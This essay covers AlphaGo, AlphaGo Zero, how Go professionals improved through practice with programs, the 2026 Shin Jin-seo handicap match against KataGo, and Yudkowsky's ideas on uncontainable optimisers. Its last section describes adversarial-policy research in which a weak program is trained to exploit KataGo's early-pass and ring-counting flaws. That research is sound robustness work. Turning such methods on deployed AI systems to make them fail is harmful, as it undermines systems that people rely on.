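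AlphaGo may simply have been weak at long, exact tactical calculations. In game 5, it missed a standard tactical trick and fell behind in one corner before winning. Strong players know that trick well, so a gap in human play can't explain the miss. Programs that learned from self-play have a similar weakness. They judge quiet positions better than any professional, but professionals still sometimes out-calculate them in a sharp fight.

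The bad moves that followed have even less to do with human games. Older programs that used the same kind of search often collapsed this way when they were losing. AlphaGo's training rewards only winning, so when every sound move seems to lose, AlphaGo can choose a crude threat that works if the opponent misses the obvious answer. A strong human player answers it, the position gets worse, and the program tries another. A person would limit the damage and wait for the opponent to make a more plausible mistake.

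In DeepMind's comparison of policy networks, AlphaGo was weaker with the alternative network available at the time, which also suggests that the human prior was not a defect overall. The alternative might still have handled this position better. The human prior probably contributed to AlphaGo's failure to anticipate move 78, but poor tactical reading better explains the loss.

Lee's win might also suggest that he was overcoming his unfamiliarity with AlphaGo, although one win doesn't establish a trend and AlphaGo won game 5. After game 2, he reportedly stayed up with other professionals to look for weaknesses. They suggested taking an early lead, complicating the position and starting a *ko*, a fight in which the players take turns recapturing a single stone. He tried all three in game 3 and lost, then won game 4 the next day. After that game, a reporter suggested that the match was uneven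 because AlphaGo had seen all of Lee's past games, while Lee had seen none of AlphaGo's. Lee said he didn't consider this important and blamed himself for his losses. Hassabis said DeepMind had not trained AlphaGo specifically on Lee's games.

Fan Hui spent longer with AlphaGo because he became an adviser to DeepMind after losing his match. He said the match had made him a better player, and Wikipedia cites a report that his world ranking rose from 633 to around 300 by March 2016. He earned that ranking against people, so if the improvement came from AlphaGo, he had learned something general about Go as well as how to cope with one unusual opponent.

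### Judging the game by territory

Professionals who analysed games 1 and 2 thought that Lee had been doing well in each before AlphaGo gained the advantage. They also criticised AlphaGo for moves that gave up points for no visible reason. But AlphaGo did not take the margin of victory into account when choosing moves, so it would choose a 90% chance of winning by one point over an 80% chance of winning by ten.

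People have good reason to want a larger lead because they expect to make mistakes. Suppose two players' remaining errors will shift the score by a random amount with a standard deviation of 5 points. A 1-point lead then wins only 58% of the time, while a 10-point lead wins 98%. For more accurate players, whose errors have a standard deviation of only half a point, a 1-point lead wins 98% of the time. Judging a position by its visible territory therefore suits games between people better than games against a very accurate opponent.

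This mistake misled the commentators and could also have made Lee lose games. Players should play safely when they think they are ahead and take risks when they are behind, so if Lee misread the board in the same way, he would have played safely when he needed to take risks. Nobody has measured how often this happened, and AlphaGo could also have won simply by choosing better moves.

Yudkowsky used the match to illustrate two ideas from his work on advanced AI. One is *edge instantiation*, the tendency of a strong optimiser to choose extreme solutions that lack features people think of as typical. People trying to win at Go usually build a visible lead, but the most reliable way to win may not involve one. The other is *cognitive uncontainability* (Yudkowsky, 2015), which means that people sometimes can't hold all of an agent's possible strategies in their minds. In the strong form, the agent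 relies on facts that people don't know, so they wouldn't recognise its strategy as good even if they saw it in advance. His example is someone in the 11th century looking at a drawing of an air conditioner.

Yudkowsky thought AlphaGo showed the strong form on a small scale, because professionals often failed to see the point of its moves even after it played them. But surprising moves alone are not evidence of strength, because under his 2015 definition an agent can be less competent than people and still be unpredictable to them if it searches a part of the space they find hard to think about.

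Before Game 4, Yudkowsky had argued that if a professional preferred one move and AlphaGo chose another, people should conclude that the professional was wrong. But AlphaGo's moves after move 78 in that game looked like mistakes and were mistakes. He then called AlphaGo "superhuman with bugs" and suggested that most of its apparently stupid moves were too clever for people to follow, while a few were actually stupid. He also acknowledged that the even-looking positions in AlphaGo's games might be a side effect of its search method rather than a sign of efficient play.

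His original rule is still likely to be right about any one move, if the program is usually right when it disagrees with professionals. It doesn't help in the rare cases when the program is badly wrong. During game 4, commentators hesitated to call the program's bad moves mistakes because they had already misjudged several of its good ones.

### AlphaGo Zero

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaGo Zero, a program that was given the rules of Go but no human games to learn from. For any position, a single network produces both a probability p(a) for each move and an estimate v of who will win. The network starts with random settings, so the first games are random too.

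The program then plays itself, running 1,600 simulations before each move. Let π(a) be the share of the search's visits that go to move a, and z the eventual result. Training adjusts the network to reduce

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a),

plus a small penalty against overfitting. The first term is smallest when the network predicts the winner correctly, and the second when its priors match what the search preferred. Since search usually finds better moves than the network does alone, each round of training gives the next search a better starting point. A new version took over the self-play only if it won more than 55% of its games in a 400-game test against the best version so far.

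This loop can correct a bad prior. When AlphaGo Zero's search finds that an unlikely move is good, the next version of the network gives that move a higher prior. AlphaGo's search always used the same human-imitating network, so its priors stayed fixed however often it found such a move. During training, AlphaGo Zero also mixes random noise into the priors for its next move, with a weight of one quarter, so that it may try any legal move. It still can't learn from positions that never come up in its own games.

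Silver and colleagues compared the versions in a tournament with five seconds per move. AlphaGo Fan had beaten Fan Hui, and AlphaGo Lee had beaten Lee Sedol. AlphaGo Master used the new kind of network and search but was first trained on human games.

| Program | Use of human games | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | Imitation, then self-play | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee | Imitation, then self-play | 3,739 |
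| AlphaGo Master | Imitation, then self-play | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero | None | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | None | 3,055 |

Master beat leading professionals 60–0 in online games in January 2017. A player would be unlikely to win 60 games in a row with less than about a 95% chance of winning each one, which corresponds to an Elo lead of roughly 500 points. Master later beat Ke Jie, then the world's top player, 3–0 in a formal match, according to *AlphaGo vs. Lee Sedol*, an online demonstration of move 37.

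After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0. A larger version trained for 40 days beat Master 89–11. The 327-point difference between their ratings predicts a score of 0.87, close to the actual 0.89.

Learning without human games was only part of the difference between Zero and AlphaGo Lee. In a separate comparison, a newer network design added about 600 Elo points, and merging the policy and value networks added about 600 more. Silver and colleagues also trained the new design to imitate human moves, and the self-taught program overtook that version within 24 hours. This shows that imitation alone is a poor way to reach top playing strength, but Master is the better comparison because it learned from human games and then from self-play. Master was still weaker than Zero, but it also kept some handcrafted inputs and quick playouts that Zero didn't use, so we can't tell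 how much of the difference came from the human games.

### What it rediscovered and what it dropped

AlphaGo Zero rediscovered much of what people know about Go without learning from human games, which would be unlikely if that knowledge were mostly about beating humans. After three hours of training, it was capturing stones greedily, as beginners do, and by 19 hours it had learned the basics of territory and of keeping groups alive. It also found several *joseki*, the standard corner sequences that professionals developed over generations. People and the program found these sequences separately, so the sequences probably reflect something about Go itself.

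AlphaGo Zero then dropped some of these sequences. After 47 hours of training, the corner sequence it played most often was one that professionals also commonly play, an invasion at the point three lines in from both edges. Later it played a new variation more often. Human habits seem a likely reason why nobody had settled on that variation before, although its frequency in self-play doesn't show how much better it is.

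AlphaGo Zero also learned things in a different order from people. A *ladder* is a chase across the board in which one player keeps threatening to capture a group and the other keeps extending it. Beginners learn ladders in their first lessons, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only late in its training. A search that branches at every step has trouble reaching the end of a ladder, while a person can follow the repeating pattern across the board. The 2016 program received information about ladders as part of its input.

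Professionals had already studied the 55 games DeepMind released in 2017, which an earlier version of AlphaGo had played against itself. Redmond told Nextgov that human knowledge was more useful along the sides and in the corners than in the centre. AlphaGo was less biased towards those areas, he said, so people found its moves in the centre hard to understand. Professionals had started to copy its early corner invasions, but without clear success, perhaps because they didn't know how to follow them up.

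Redmond also suspected that people might still play a few joseki better than AlphaGo did. He couldn't check, because the two copies of AlphaGo avoided these sequences in their games against each other. If he was right, self-play can be expected to leave this kind of gap, since neither copy forces the other to learn how to respond to them.

### Does disagreement mean error?

Silver and colleagues measured how often AlphaGo Zero's network gave its highest probability to the move that a professional had played. The smaller version matched the professional's move 49.0% of the time, and the larger one 51.3%.

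Gavin Leech (2018) argued in *A ceiling for human expertise* that the best Go players must choose a suboptimal move at least half the time, because AlphaGo Zero plays far better than any person and would have chosen a different move about half the time. Go has simple rules and clear feedback, which should make it easier to master than most fields. He concluded that experts in more complicated fields probably make suboptimal decisions at least half the time as well.

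Two players can choose different moves without either being wrong. On an empty board, the four corners are equivalent by symmetry. Two perfect players who each chose a corner at random would disagree 75% of the time, and neither would be worse off. Later positions rarely have exact symmetries, but they often have several moves of almost equal value.

The figures for other networks support this objection. Even a network of the same design that was trained only to predict human moves agreed with professionals just 54.3% of the time. It had studied mostly amateur games, which may have lowered its score a little, but much of the disagreement must come from good players choosing different moves. AlphaGo Zero's unusual play accounts for perhaps three to five percentage points of its disagreement with professionals. Its larger, stronger version also agreed with them slightly more often than the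 smaller one, which is the opposite of what we would expect if every disagreement were a human error.

The measurement also compares professionals' moves with the network's first choice before any search, which is not always the move AlphaGo Zero would play. The network alone is rated about 2,000 points below the full program. Some disagreements may therefore be cases where the professional was right and search would have corrected the network.

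Considering perfect play makes the problem with Leech's estimate clearer. Since komi rules out draws, every position is a win for one side if both play perfectly. Strictly, a move is an error only if it turns a won position into a lost one. If half of all moves were errors of this kind, the winning side would change about 100 times in a 200-move game, which seems far too many for professional games.

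A better measure is the average loss per move, meaning how much worse the chosen move is than the best one available. Suppose one player departs from the best move half the time and loses 0.1 points of territory each time, while another departs from it a tenth of the time but loses 3 points each time. Over 120 moves, the first player gives up 6 points and the second gives up 36. Leech's method would rate the first player as worse.

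Leech pointed out that his argument treats the moves in a game as independent, which they are not. A move may be good only if the player knows how to follow it up, so the best move for AlphaGo Zero may not be the best one for a person. Extending his argument from Go to other fields has a similar weakness. If complicated fields offer more choices of nearly equal value, two excellent experts could disagree more often than in Go without making more serious mistakes.

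AlphaGo Zero's network also predicted the winners of professional games better than the human-trained network did, which is harder to explain as a difference in taste. Its mean squared error was 0.177, against 0.207 for the human-trained network and 0.25 for always guessing 50%. The comparison was not quite fair, because the human-trained network's training had put little weight on predicting results. Still, AlphaGo Zero had trained without human games, and its predictions worked well on positions from professional play. If self-play had fitted them closely to AlphaGo Zero's own style, they should have been worse.

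### Stronger, stranger or both

AlphaGo Zero's victories don't by themselves show how much it benefited from being stronger and how much from playing in an unfamiliar way. The strongest opponents in its published matches were earlier versions of AlphaGo, all of which had started with human games. AlphaGo Zero's play lay partly outside what they had learned from, so unfamiliarity may have contributed to scores of 100–0 and 89–11. But its opponents' human-influenced style was also unfamiliar to AlphaGo Zero, so a large difference in strength is the more likely explanation, though unfamiliarity may not have affected both sides equally. The programs also did not learn between games, so we can't tell whether the losers would have caught up with practice.

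The ratings are only indirect evidence of AlphaGo Zero's strength against people. Silver and colleagues warned that ratings from games between AlphaGo versions would be unrealistically high, so they included the matches against Fan Hui and Lee to connect the scale to people. AlphaGo Lee beat people and AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Lee, so AlphaGo Zero should beat people by even more. With leads this large it probably would, but a player can lose to one opponent and still beat another who defeated that opponent, and weak play has since beaten KataGo despite its very high rating. A direct test needs people who have had years to get used to machines, as Shin Jin-seo had before his match in 2026.

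## Go professionals after ten years of practice with machines

When Lee Sedol played AlphaGo in 2016, hardly anyone had practised against a program of that strength. Professionals now practise against stronger ones every day. If people lost to machines partly because the machines were unfamiliar, ten years of practice should have made the losses smaller. Researchers have measured how professionals' play against each other changed over this period. In July 2026, the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, played a three-game match against the self-taught program KataGo, which tested the effect of that practice directly.

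### How professionals use the programs

DeepMind never released AlphaGo to the public, so at first professionals could only study its published games. From late 2017 they could also explore their own ideas with Leela Zero, a free program built on AlphaGo Zero's method. KataGo, which the American programmer David Wu released later, added an estimate of the score. The Go teacher Nate Morse told the game designer Frank Lantz in an interview that this made KataGo more useful for learning, because people judge a game by counting points. A player can try a move they believe in, see the estimated score drop by three points, and play through the continuations to find out why.

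Go programs such as KataGo are now used everywhere in serious study, according to *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*. But the best players don't accept everything the programs recommend. Morse said that Shin, when commenting on his own championship games, sometimes points out KataGo recommendations he thinks are mistakes. Morse also believes that professionals now memorise fewer long openings than they used to and rely more on general principles learned from the programs.

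### What changed in professional play

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, studied about 5.86 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. They looked only at the first 60 moves of each game. For every move, they had KataGo choose its own move in the same position and estimate the chance of winning after each of the two. They then defined

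decision quality = 100 − (winning chance after KataGo's move − winning chance after the player's move),

with both chances in percentage points. If KataGo's move would give a 55% chance of winning and the player's move 52%, the player's move scores 97.

The novelty score is 60 minus the number of the first move in a game that produces a sequence not found in any earlier game in the database. A game that first departs from earlier games at move 10 scores 50, and one that does so at move 25 scores 35.

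Decision quality barely changed between 1950 and 2016, then rose sharply. Novelty had been slowly declining, because a growing record of past games makes it harder to play something new, but it also rose sharply at about the same time. The table shows how quality changed for the first new move in each game and for all other moves, after adjusting for differences between players and stages of the game.

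| Average quality, in percentage points | Before strong programs | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| First new move of the game | −0.61 | +0.50 | +1.11 |
| All other moves | 0 (baseline) | +0.60 | +0.60 |

Before 2016, moves that departed from the record of earlier games were usually worse than known moves. Afterwards the difference almost vanished. New moves improved more than known ones but were still slightly worse on average, so Scientific American's *AI's Victories in Go Inspire Better Human Game Playing* was inaccurate in reporting that they contributed more to quality.

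Each player makes 30 of the first 60 moves, so if an improvement of 0.6 percentage points per move simply accumulates, a player at the later standard would come out of the opening about 18 percentage points ahead of a player at the earlier one. However, this advantage is KataGo's estimate, which assumes near-perfect play for the rest of the game. Between two people, later mistakes would wipe out some of it.

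The timing suggests that the programs caused the improvement, and a natural experiment supports this. *Computers and chess masters* reports that professionals doing military service in the Korean Army, who had no access to the new programs, did not improve significantly, while their peers with access did. It also cites a study in which younger players improved considerably more than older ones. The essayist Henrik Karlsson points out that the change began about 18 months after AlphaGo beat Lee, around the time Leela Zero came out. Players apparently needed a program to practise with, not just evidence that a machine could play better.

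Researchers disagree about how practice with machines helps players. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) suggests that players benefit from seeing the program's reasoning, meaning the continuations it considered. Karlsson suspects they benefit more from seeing huge numbers of good moves, even without an explanation. A reader of his essay replied that strong players get both at once by asking why the program didn't play the obvious reply, forcing that reply on the board, and learning which stone makes it fail.

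### More than memorised openings

Minkyu Shin and colleagues tested whether professionals had improved simply by memorising the programs' moves. When they excluded the roughly 40% of professionals' moves that matched KataGo's first choice, they found a similar improvement in the rest. Move quality also rose between moves 21 and 50, although by move 21, 99% of games no longer matched any earlier recorded game. It rose even in the moves players made immediately after an opponent departed from KataGo's choices, when a memorised sequence should have stopped being useful.

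The researchers ran similar checks on novelty. New moves came earlier in the game even when KataGo would not have chosen them. The trend also hardly changed when the researchers added 600,000 moves from games between programs to the record, dated just before 2016 so that a move copied from a program would no longer count as new.

These tests make pure memorisation unlikely, but they don't show how much of the improvement came from understanding. A whole-board position is new if even one corner differs from every earlier game, yet a player can play a memorised sequence in another corner. Players can also memorise how to punish common deviations. And a move that isn't KataGo's first choice may be its second, or the first choice of a different program.

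The improvement suggests that professionals had shared bad habits. They made little progress in the opening during 66 years of playing each other, then improved within a few years once they had a different kind of opponent, as we would expect if players mostly corrected the mistakes that other people knew how to punish. But a much stronger human teacher might have exposed the same mistakes, so the result doesn't show that the programs' unfamiliar style mattered separately from their strength. The study also includes only games between people, so it shows that professionals became better at Go, but not how much they improved against machines.

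### A misread graph

A graph of average move quality has a narrow band around the line, which shows the uncertainty in the average, not the range of players. In a popular essay summarizing this research, Karlsson read the band as the range and claimed that within a few years the weakest professionals were better than the strongest players from before AlphaGo. Karlsson added a correction after the writer Gwern pointed out the mistake.

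Suppose 400 players differ in quality with a standard deviation of 1 point. The uncertainty in their average is then 1/√400, or 0.05 points. If the average rises by 0.6 points, the uncertainty band around the new average will lie far above the old one, but about 27% of the earlier players would still be better than the later average. The study doesn't report how the improvement was spread among players, so it gives no reason to think an ordinary professional today could beat Lee Sedol at his best.

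Of all moves, 40% matched KataGo's choice and 60% didn't. Karlsson mistakenly presents these figures as shares of the improvement, with 40% coming from moves players could have memorised and 60% from their own ideas.

### The terms of the 2026 match

Shin Jin-seo's match marked ten years since Lee's. He said beforehand that he chose to play with a two-stone handicap because people could not beat AI in an even game. In a two-stone game, the weaker player takes Black and starts with two stones on the board, in effect making two moves before White makes one. White also received only half a point of komi instead of the usual 7.5, so Shin kept the advantage of moving first as well as the extra stone. Together these advantages were worth about 18.5 points.

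Broadcasters put Shin's chance of winning at 99% at the start of each game. That figure assumed that a program as good as KataGo would play both sides, so it was not a forecast for a person. Morse told Lantz that FineArt, a strong program from the Chinese company Tencent, wins about 90% of its casual online games against professionals who get the same handicap. Shin had never beaten a similarly strong program at two stones in practice, according to International Business Times' *Go World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Shocks AI KataGo With 4.5-Point Win*. He thought three stones would make him the favourite.

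The organisers also restricted KataGo. Shin had five hours per game, then 30 seconds a move, while KataGo had to play each move within 20 seconds. KataGo also had to stop calculating while Shin was thinking, according to *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) in the Guangzhou newspaper 羊城晚报.

Morse said KataGo's handicap mode was also off. Wu trained KataGo for this mode on games in which one side could search more positions than the other. The side with more search learned to play aggressive moves that a weaker opponent would struggle to answer. Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run* says KataGo's ability to play handicap games was one reason for its popularity online, so turning the mode off may have made a real difference.

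| Game | Moves | Result for Shin | Points lost from his starting lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (July 17) | 245 | Resigned, about 28.8 points behind | About 47 |
| 2 (July 19) | 290 | Won by 4.5 | About 14 |
| 3 (July 21) | 221 | Won by 11.5 | About 7 |

### Game 1: reading a plan into an odd move

Shin planned to avoid fights and protect his lead. KataGo played its second move three spaces from Black's stone in the upper-right corner, which is unusually far. Shin estimated afterwards that the move lost KataGo about a point, but he also said, "that single move made all of my preparation over the past month useless" (Son, *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*). His preparation had become fitted to the moves KataGo usually plays.

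Morse's explanation, based partly on his memory of an interview with Shin, is that Shin thought the odd move meant KataGo was trying to exploit him instead of playing the best moves. He became too cautious, fell into a passive position and then overcompensated by starting a fight in the centre. Around move 103 he tried to split White's groups, and the winning chances turned against him for the first time. KataGo then captured five of his stones in the lower-right corner.

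This way of reading an opponent makes sense between people, because a professional who plays a strange move early in an important game has probably studied it at home and hopes the opponent will go wrong. KataGo chose its strange move without preparation, through a search that includes a little randomness, and the move was probably a small mistake. Morse also suspected a deliberate trick when he saw it, and he still finds it hard to explain why KataGo played it with the handicap mode off.

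The game is suggestive evidence for an unfamiliarity effect, because a slightly bad move by KataGo seems to have hurt a top player. But Shin's decisive mistake came about 100 moves later, in a fight elsewhere on the board. KataGo could have won that fight through strength alone, and programs usually beat professionals at this handicap even when they open normally.

### Game 2: a sequence of more than 50 moves

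Joseki are standard corner sequences that give both players a fair result when the rest of the board is empty. Most are much shorter than the one in game 2, which ran to 53 moves and settled about a quarter of the board. This joseki, called the flying knife, became popular after AlphaGo. Shin played it without an error, although professionals who have studied it for years still make mistakes in it against each other.

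Accounts differ on who chose the sequence. Korea JoongAng Daily writes that KataGo opened the game with it, while 羊城晚报 writes that Shin chose it to leave KataGo less room to catch up. The more detailed report in International Business Times supports both in part. Shin took the lower-right star point, a different move from his in game 1. KataGo began the sequence by invading that corner, and Shin then chose a complicated variation over a simpler one that would have ended it sooner.

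The long sequence suited Shin because KataGo could not outplay him on moves he knew by heart. He lost about 14 points over the whole game. If he lost none in his 26 or so joseki moves, he lost an average of about 0.12 points on each of his other 119 moves. At that rate, he would have lost about 3 more points during the joseki and been ahead by only 1.5. The benefit was probably larger than 3 points, since a mistake in a complicated opening usually loses more points than one in the endgame.

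Morse told Lantz that KataGo thought the sequence would be too difficult for its opponent and did not expect a person to have memorised it. This interpretation is hard to reconcile with his own point that KataGo has no information about whether it is playing a person. With the handicap mode off, KataGo's search assumes that the opponent will choose moves much as KataGo would, regardless of what a person finds difficult or has memorised. A simpler explanation is that KataGo kept choosing the moves that looked best against a player like itself, and no setting made it save complicated parts of the board for later.

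Shin still had to protect his lead for more than 200 moves. Around move 102 he cut White's large central group in two instead of connecting his stones safely. He said afterwards that he had checked the clock and would not have made the cut if he had been short of time. His estimated winning chance fell to 89% during the fight, but he kept the lead.

That decision went against a habit professionals have developed from playing machines. A human opponent who leaves a weak group undefended may have missed the danger, so it is worth attacking to find out. According to 羊城晚报, when a program does the same, players feel almost certain that it has an answer, so they avoid the fight. They are usually right, but players who always back off will never discover the cases in which the program has no good answer. Experience with machines can therefore create a blind spot too.

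Morse goes further and argues that Shin calculated better than KataGo in all three games, and that KataGo was better at judging which of several good outcomes was best. This fits what professionals have noticed about self-taught programs in sharp fights. But it is one teacher's opinion, KataGo had 20 seconds a move, and Shin's attempt to split White's groups in game 1 failed badly.

### Game 3: protecting a lead

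In the last game KataGo opened at a different point in the corner, and Shin concentrated on securing territory. His estimated chance of winning never fell below 95%. Shin thought KataGo had a weakness. "Even when it is behind, it doesn't take desperate risks," he said afterwards, according to The Korea Times.

A player who is far behind will usually start a fight or set a trap, even if the correct reply would make things worse, because the opponent might miss it. KataGo learned from games against copies of itself, which rarely miss such replies, so its training rarely rewarded these gambles. The handicap mode is meant to correct this. With the mode off, KataGo seems to have been fitted to its own opponent pool, and Shin could give up a few points to simplify the position without facing much pressure.

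Shin lost only about 7 points in the whole game, but he could simplify because he was already ahead. In a close game, the same safe moves would have lost him the lead. Moving first is also worth roughly 7 points, so Morse calculated that Shin could have played KataGo almost evenly with no extra stone if White received no komi, though Morse said he didn't believe it.

### Did Shin adapt?

The number of points Shin lost from his starting lead fell from 47 to 14 and then 7. Nobody gets much stronger at Go in four days, so if the trend is real, it suggests he learned to handle this particular opponent. People can learn this kind of thing quickly. In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, David Wu says that a person can often grasp a concept from a few examples, while a neural network must be trained on many variations of it.

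But three games are too few to establish a trend. The figure for game 1 is also inflated, because a losing player takes risks that usually make the final margin worse. And KataGo never repeated its strange opening, so we don't know whether Shin would have coped with it better a second time.

The result suggests that Shin had a better chance than professionals usually have at this handicap. A player with a 10% chance in each game would win at least two out of three only about 3% of the time, while a player with a 30% chance would do so 22% of the time. But Shin is the best player in the world and had five hours to think, whereas professionals who play FineArt online get a minute per move. Those differences could explain his result even if he had not adapted specifically to KataGo.

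Park Jung-sang, a professional who commentated on the match, thought that without ten years of learning from AI, even a three-stone handicap would have been difficult for people. There is little direct evidence for or against this. A forum thread, *Have the new AI-inspired patterns influenced the way handicap games are played?*, describes a series in which the Korean professional Yoonyoung Kim lost every game to an earlier version of KataGo, mostly at three stones. She was not the top player of her time, so comparing her results with Shin's is weak evidence of how much professionals have improved.

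Shin won by combining ordinary strong Go with knowledge of how KataGo plays, much of which he gained by practising with similar programs. He did not use KataGo's known weakness in judging encircled groups. The match is therefore better evidence that people can learn from a machine than that they can find its weaknesses.

### The gap that remains

Even after this practice, Shin needed a lead of about 18.5 points and a restricted opponent to win two games out of three. He said he couldn't be confident of beating KataGo consistently with two stones. Before the match, some analysts had thought that even a top professional might need six stones. The result makes that estimate look too pessimistic for Shin, at least under these conditions, but he did not claim he could win an even game.

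Ratings don't reliably measure the gap. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* compares AlphaGo Zero's rating with a human maximum below 3,900. With a difference of almost 1,300 points, a person at that maximum would win fewer than one game in a thousand, but AlphaGo Zero earned its rating mostly against other programs. The handicap is a more direct measure because people and programs have played each other at it.

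Unfamiliarity can't explain much of those 18.5 points. Shin has practised against programs like KataGo for years, could run KataGo itself at home, and prepared specifically for this match. An opponent's style can still surprise him, as it did in game 1, but most of the remainder must come from a difference in strength.

Morse thinks KataGo is within about 14 points of perfect play, because strong programs can barely beat each other. But their close results may be misleading, since programs trained in similar ways could share the same mistakes, as professionals did before 2016.

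The sponsors hope to hold the match every year. Morse expects them to keep the two-stone handicap next time but let KataGo search for moves during its opponent's turns and turn on its handicap mode. Shin would then face a program trained specifically to create difficulties for weaker players.

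## How a weak program beats KataGo

Shin Jin-seo needed a two-stone handicap to win games against KataGo, but a program that plays like a novice beats it without one. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained the program and describe it in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. The program won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo's strongest network of 2022, with KataGo set to play well above human strength. Human amateurs beat the program, so it can't be winning because it is better at Go overall.

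Gleave and other colleagues had tried the idea in 2020 on simulated humanoid robots that had learned two-player contests through self-play. Programs trained only to beat these robots succeeded, often by provoking small changes in how the robots moved. But the robots performed below human level, so they may have been vulnerable only because they weren't very good. KataGo plays better than any person, so attacking it could test whether greater skill removes the vulnerability.

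### How KataGo learned

KataGo learns from self-play by AlphaGo Zero's method, but David Wu also trained its network to predict things such as the opponent's next move and which player will own each point. These extra predictions don't affect KataGo's choice of move, but they make training faster. Wang and colleagues estimate that training the 2022 network took about 57 million games of self-play and at least 15,881 GPU-days (days of work by one V100, a processor often used to train neural networks).

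KataGo's strength depends on how many simulations it runs before each move. Without any search, it plays like a weak professional. Wang and colleagues estimate that it overtakes the best human players at about 128 simulations and is more than 600 Elo points above them at 512. They linked ratings across several programs to get these figures, which assumes that a player who beats strong opponents also beats weak ones. Their own attack is an exception, but the figures are probably a fair guide to ordinary games.

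### Training against a frozen opponent

In self-play, the opponent changes as the learner improves. Wang and colleagues instead froze KataGo and trained an adversarial policy in games against it. The adversary learned only from its own moves in these games, because they wanted it to exploit KataGo rather than copy it.

KataGo searches as if its opponent played like KataGo, whereas the adversary's search uses KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. Whenever a simulation reaches KataGo's turn, the search picks a move at random according to the probabilities that KataGo's network gives. It searches normally on the adversary's own turns, so it can find plans that work against KataGo but would fail against most players. The method requires running KataGo's network, which anyone can download, but not access to its internal settings.

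The adversary started with random settings and would have lost every game to the full program, so it first played an early, weak version of KataGo and moved to a stronger one each time its win rate passed a threshold. After it reached the newest network, Wang and colleagues gradually increased KataGo's search to as many as 131,072 simulations per move. The adversary used 600 simulations per move and a network that needs about one fiftieth as much computation per position as KataGo's.

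Wang and colleagues were looking for intransitivity, where the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats ordinary players, and ordinary players beat the adversary. A win by a stronger Go player would not have counted as a successful attack.

### Winning through an early pass

The first adversary trained for 20.4 GPU-days, using 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo, and won 99.9% of its games against KataGo without search. It secured one corner and left scattered stones in the large area that KataGo controlled. People would agree that those stones were dead and remove them before scoring. But under the computer rules that KataGo had trained with, stones count unless the opponent has captured them. KataGo passed without capturing them, the adversary passed too, and KataGo lost on points.

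In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost 247 times. After its last move, its average prediction was a win by about 135 points, but it was about to lose by 86.

Critics called this a scoring trick, and Wang acknowledged that the attack relied on "weird rule technicalities". KataGo had trained under these rules, so the mistake was real, but it was easy to fix. With just eight simulations per move, KataGo cut the adversary's win rate to 15%. When Wang and colleagues added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

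### Winning by capturing a ring

Wang and colleagues then trained another adversary against KataGo with the passing rule in place. It wins by capturing a large group of stones, and it works just as well without the rule.

| KataGo's simulations per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

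At 10 million simulations, KataGo needs over an hour per move even on high-end consumer hardware. The adversary took 2,223 GPU-days to train, 14% of Wang and colleagues' estimate for KataGo. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) gives a higher estimate of KataGo's training compute, which lowers the share to about 10%.

In a typical game, the adversary plays so badly that KataGo's estimated chance of winning passes 90% within ten moves. The adversary then builds a small group that looks dead, and KataGo surrounds it with a connected ring of stones. Over the next 100 moves or more, the adversary slowly surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo could still save the ring with moves that a player with a few months' experience might find. But it usually keeps estimating its chance of winning at above 99%, often until one move before the adversary captures the ring.

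The adversary lost to players on a public server, where it ranked around 17 kyu. It also lost twice to a novice on the research team, by 36.5 and 65.5 points. These tests were slightly unfair to the adversary because its search still modeled its opponent as KataGo, but Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model of people would have helped much.

Ratings give a rough estimate of the size of the upset. Wang and colleagues put GnuGo, an old program that plays at 10 or 11 kyu, about 2,000 Elo points below Lee Sedol. A 17-kyu player is weaker than GnuGo, and KataGo is stronger than Lee, so the Elo formula would give the adversary less than one win in 100,000 games. Ratings are unreliable over such a large gap, but no plausible correction would bring the prediction near 97%.

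### Why KataGo misjudges rings

Wu explained the likely cause in the LessWrong discussion *Go has been un-solved*. KataGo's network is convolutional, so each layer combines information only from neighbouring points. To count the liberties of a long group, the network has to pass running totals from stone to stone. This works on a line or a branching shape, where the network counts each liberty once, but on a ring the total can travel all the way round, so the network may count the same liberties again. A ring with six liberties, which the opponent can capture in six moves, might then appear to have twelve.

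When Wu edited problem positions to break the ring, KataGo's mistake disappeared, even if the inner group was still surrounded. Wang and colleagues got the same result by changing the colour of a single stone. The change barely affected the score and left the best moves the same, but many KataGo networks evaluated the position very differently. Wu said he was more than 70% confident in the broad explanation.

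The other half of his explanation is that large, vulnerable rings probably appear in fewer than one game in 1,000. If a network lost every such game but otherwise matched an opponent that handles rings correctly, its win rate would fall from 50% to 49.95%, or about a third of an Elo point. A difference this small does little to push training from a counting method that works almost everywhere to one that is harder to learn.

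More search helps only partly, because most simulations end with the same network evaluating a position. The search detects the danger only if it reaches the capture or comes close to it. Wang and colleagues took ten positions where KataGo had made the losing move with 1,600 simulations, and found that with 500,000 it chose a correct move in eight. But an adversary trained against more search sets deeper traps. In five positions from games that KataGo lost at 1 million simulations per move, it still chose a losing move after 1 billion simulations.

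### Other programs and human attackers

Without further training, the ring adversary won 6.1% of 132 games against Leela Zero and 3.5% of 142 games against ELF OpenGo, another program stronger than people. These win rates are low, but a novice would normally win none of these games, and the adversary's search was still predicting KataGo's replies rather than those of the program it was playing. Wang and colleagues also describe a separate attack by Finbarr Timbers and others on a copy of AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero. The attack won 90% of games when the copy played without search and 65% when it used 800 simulations.

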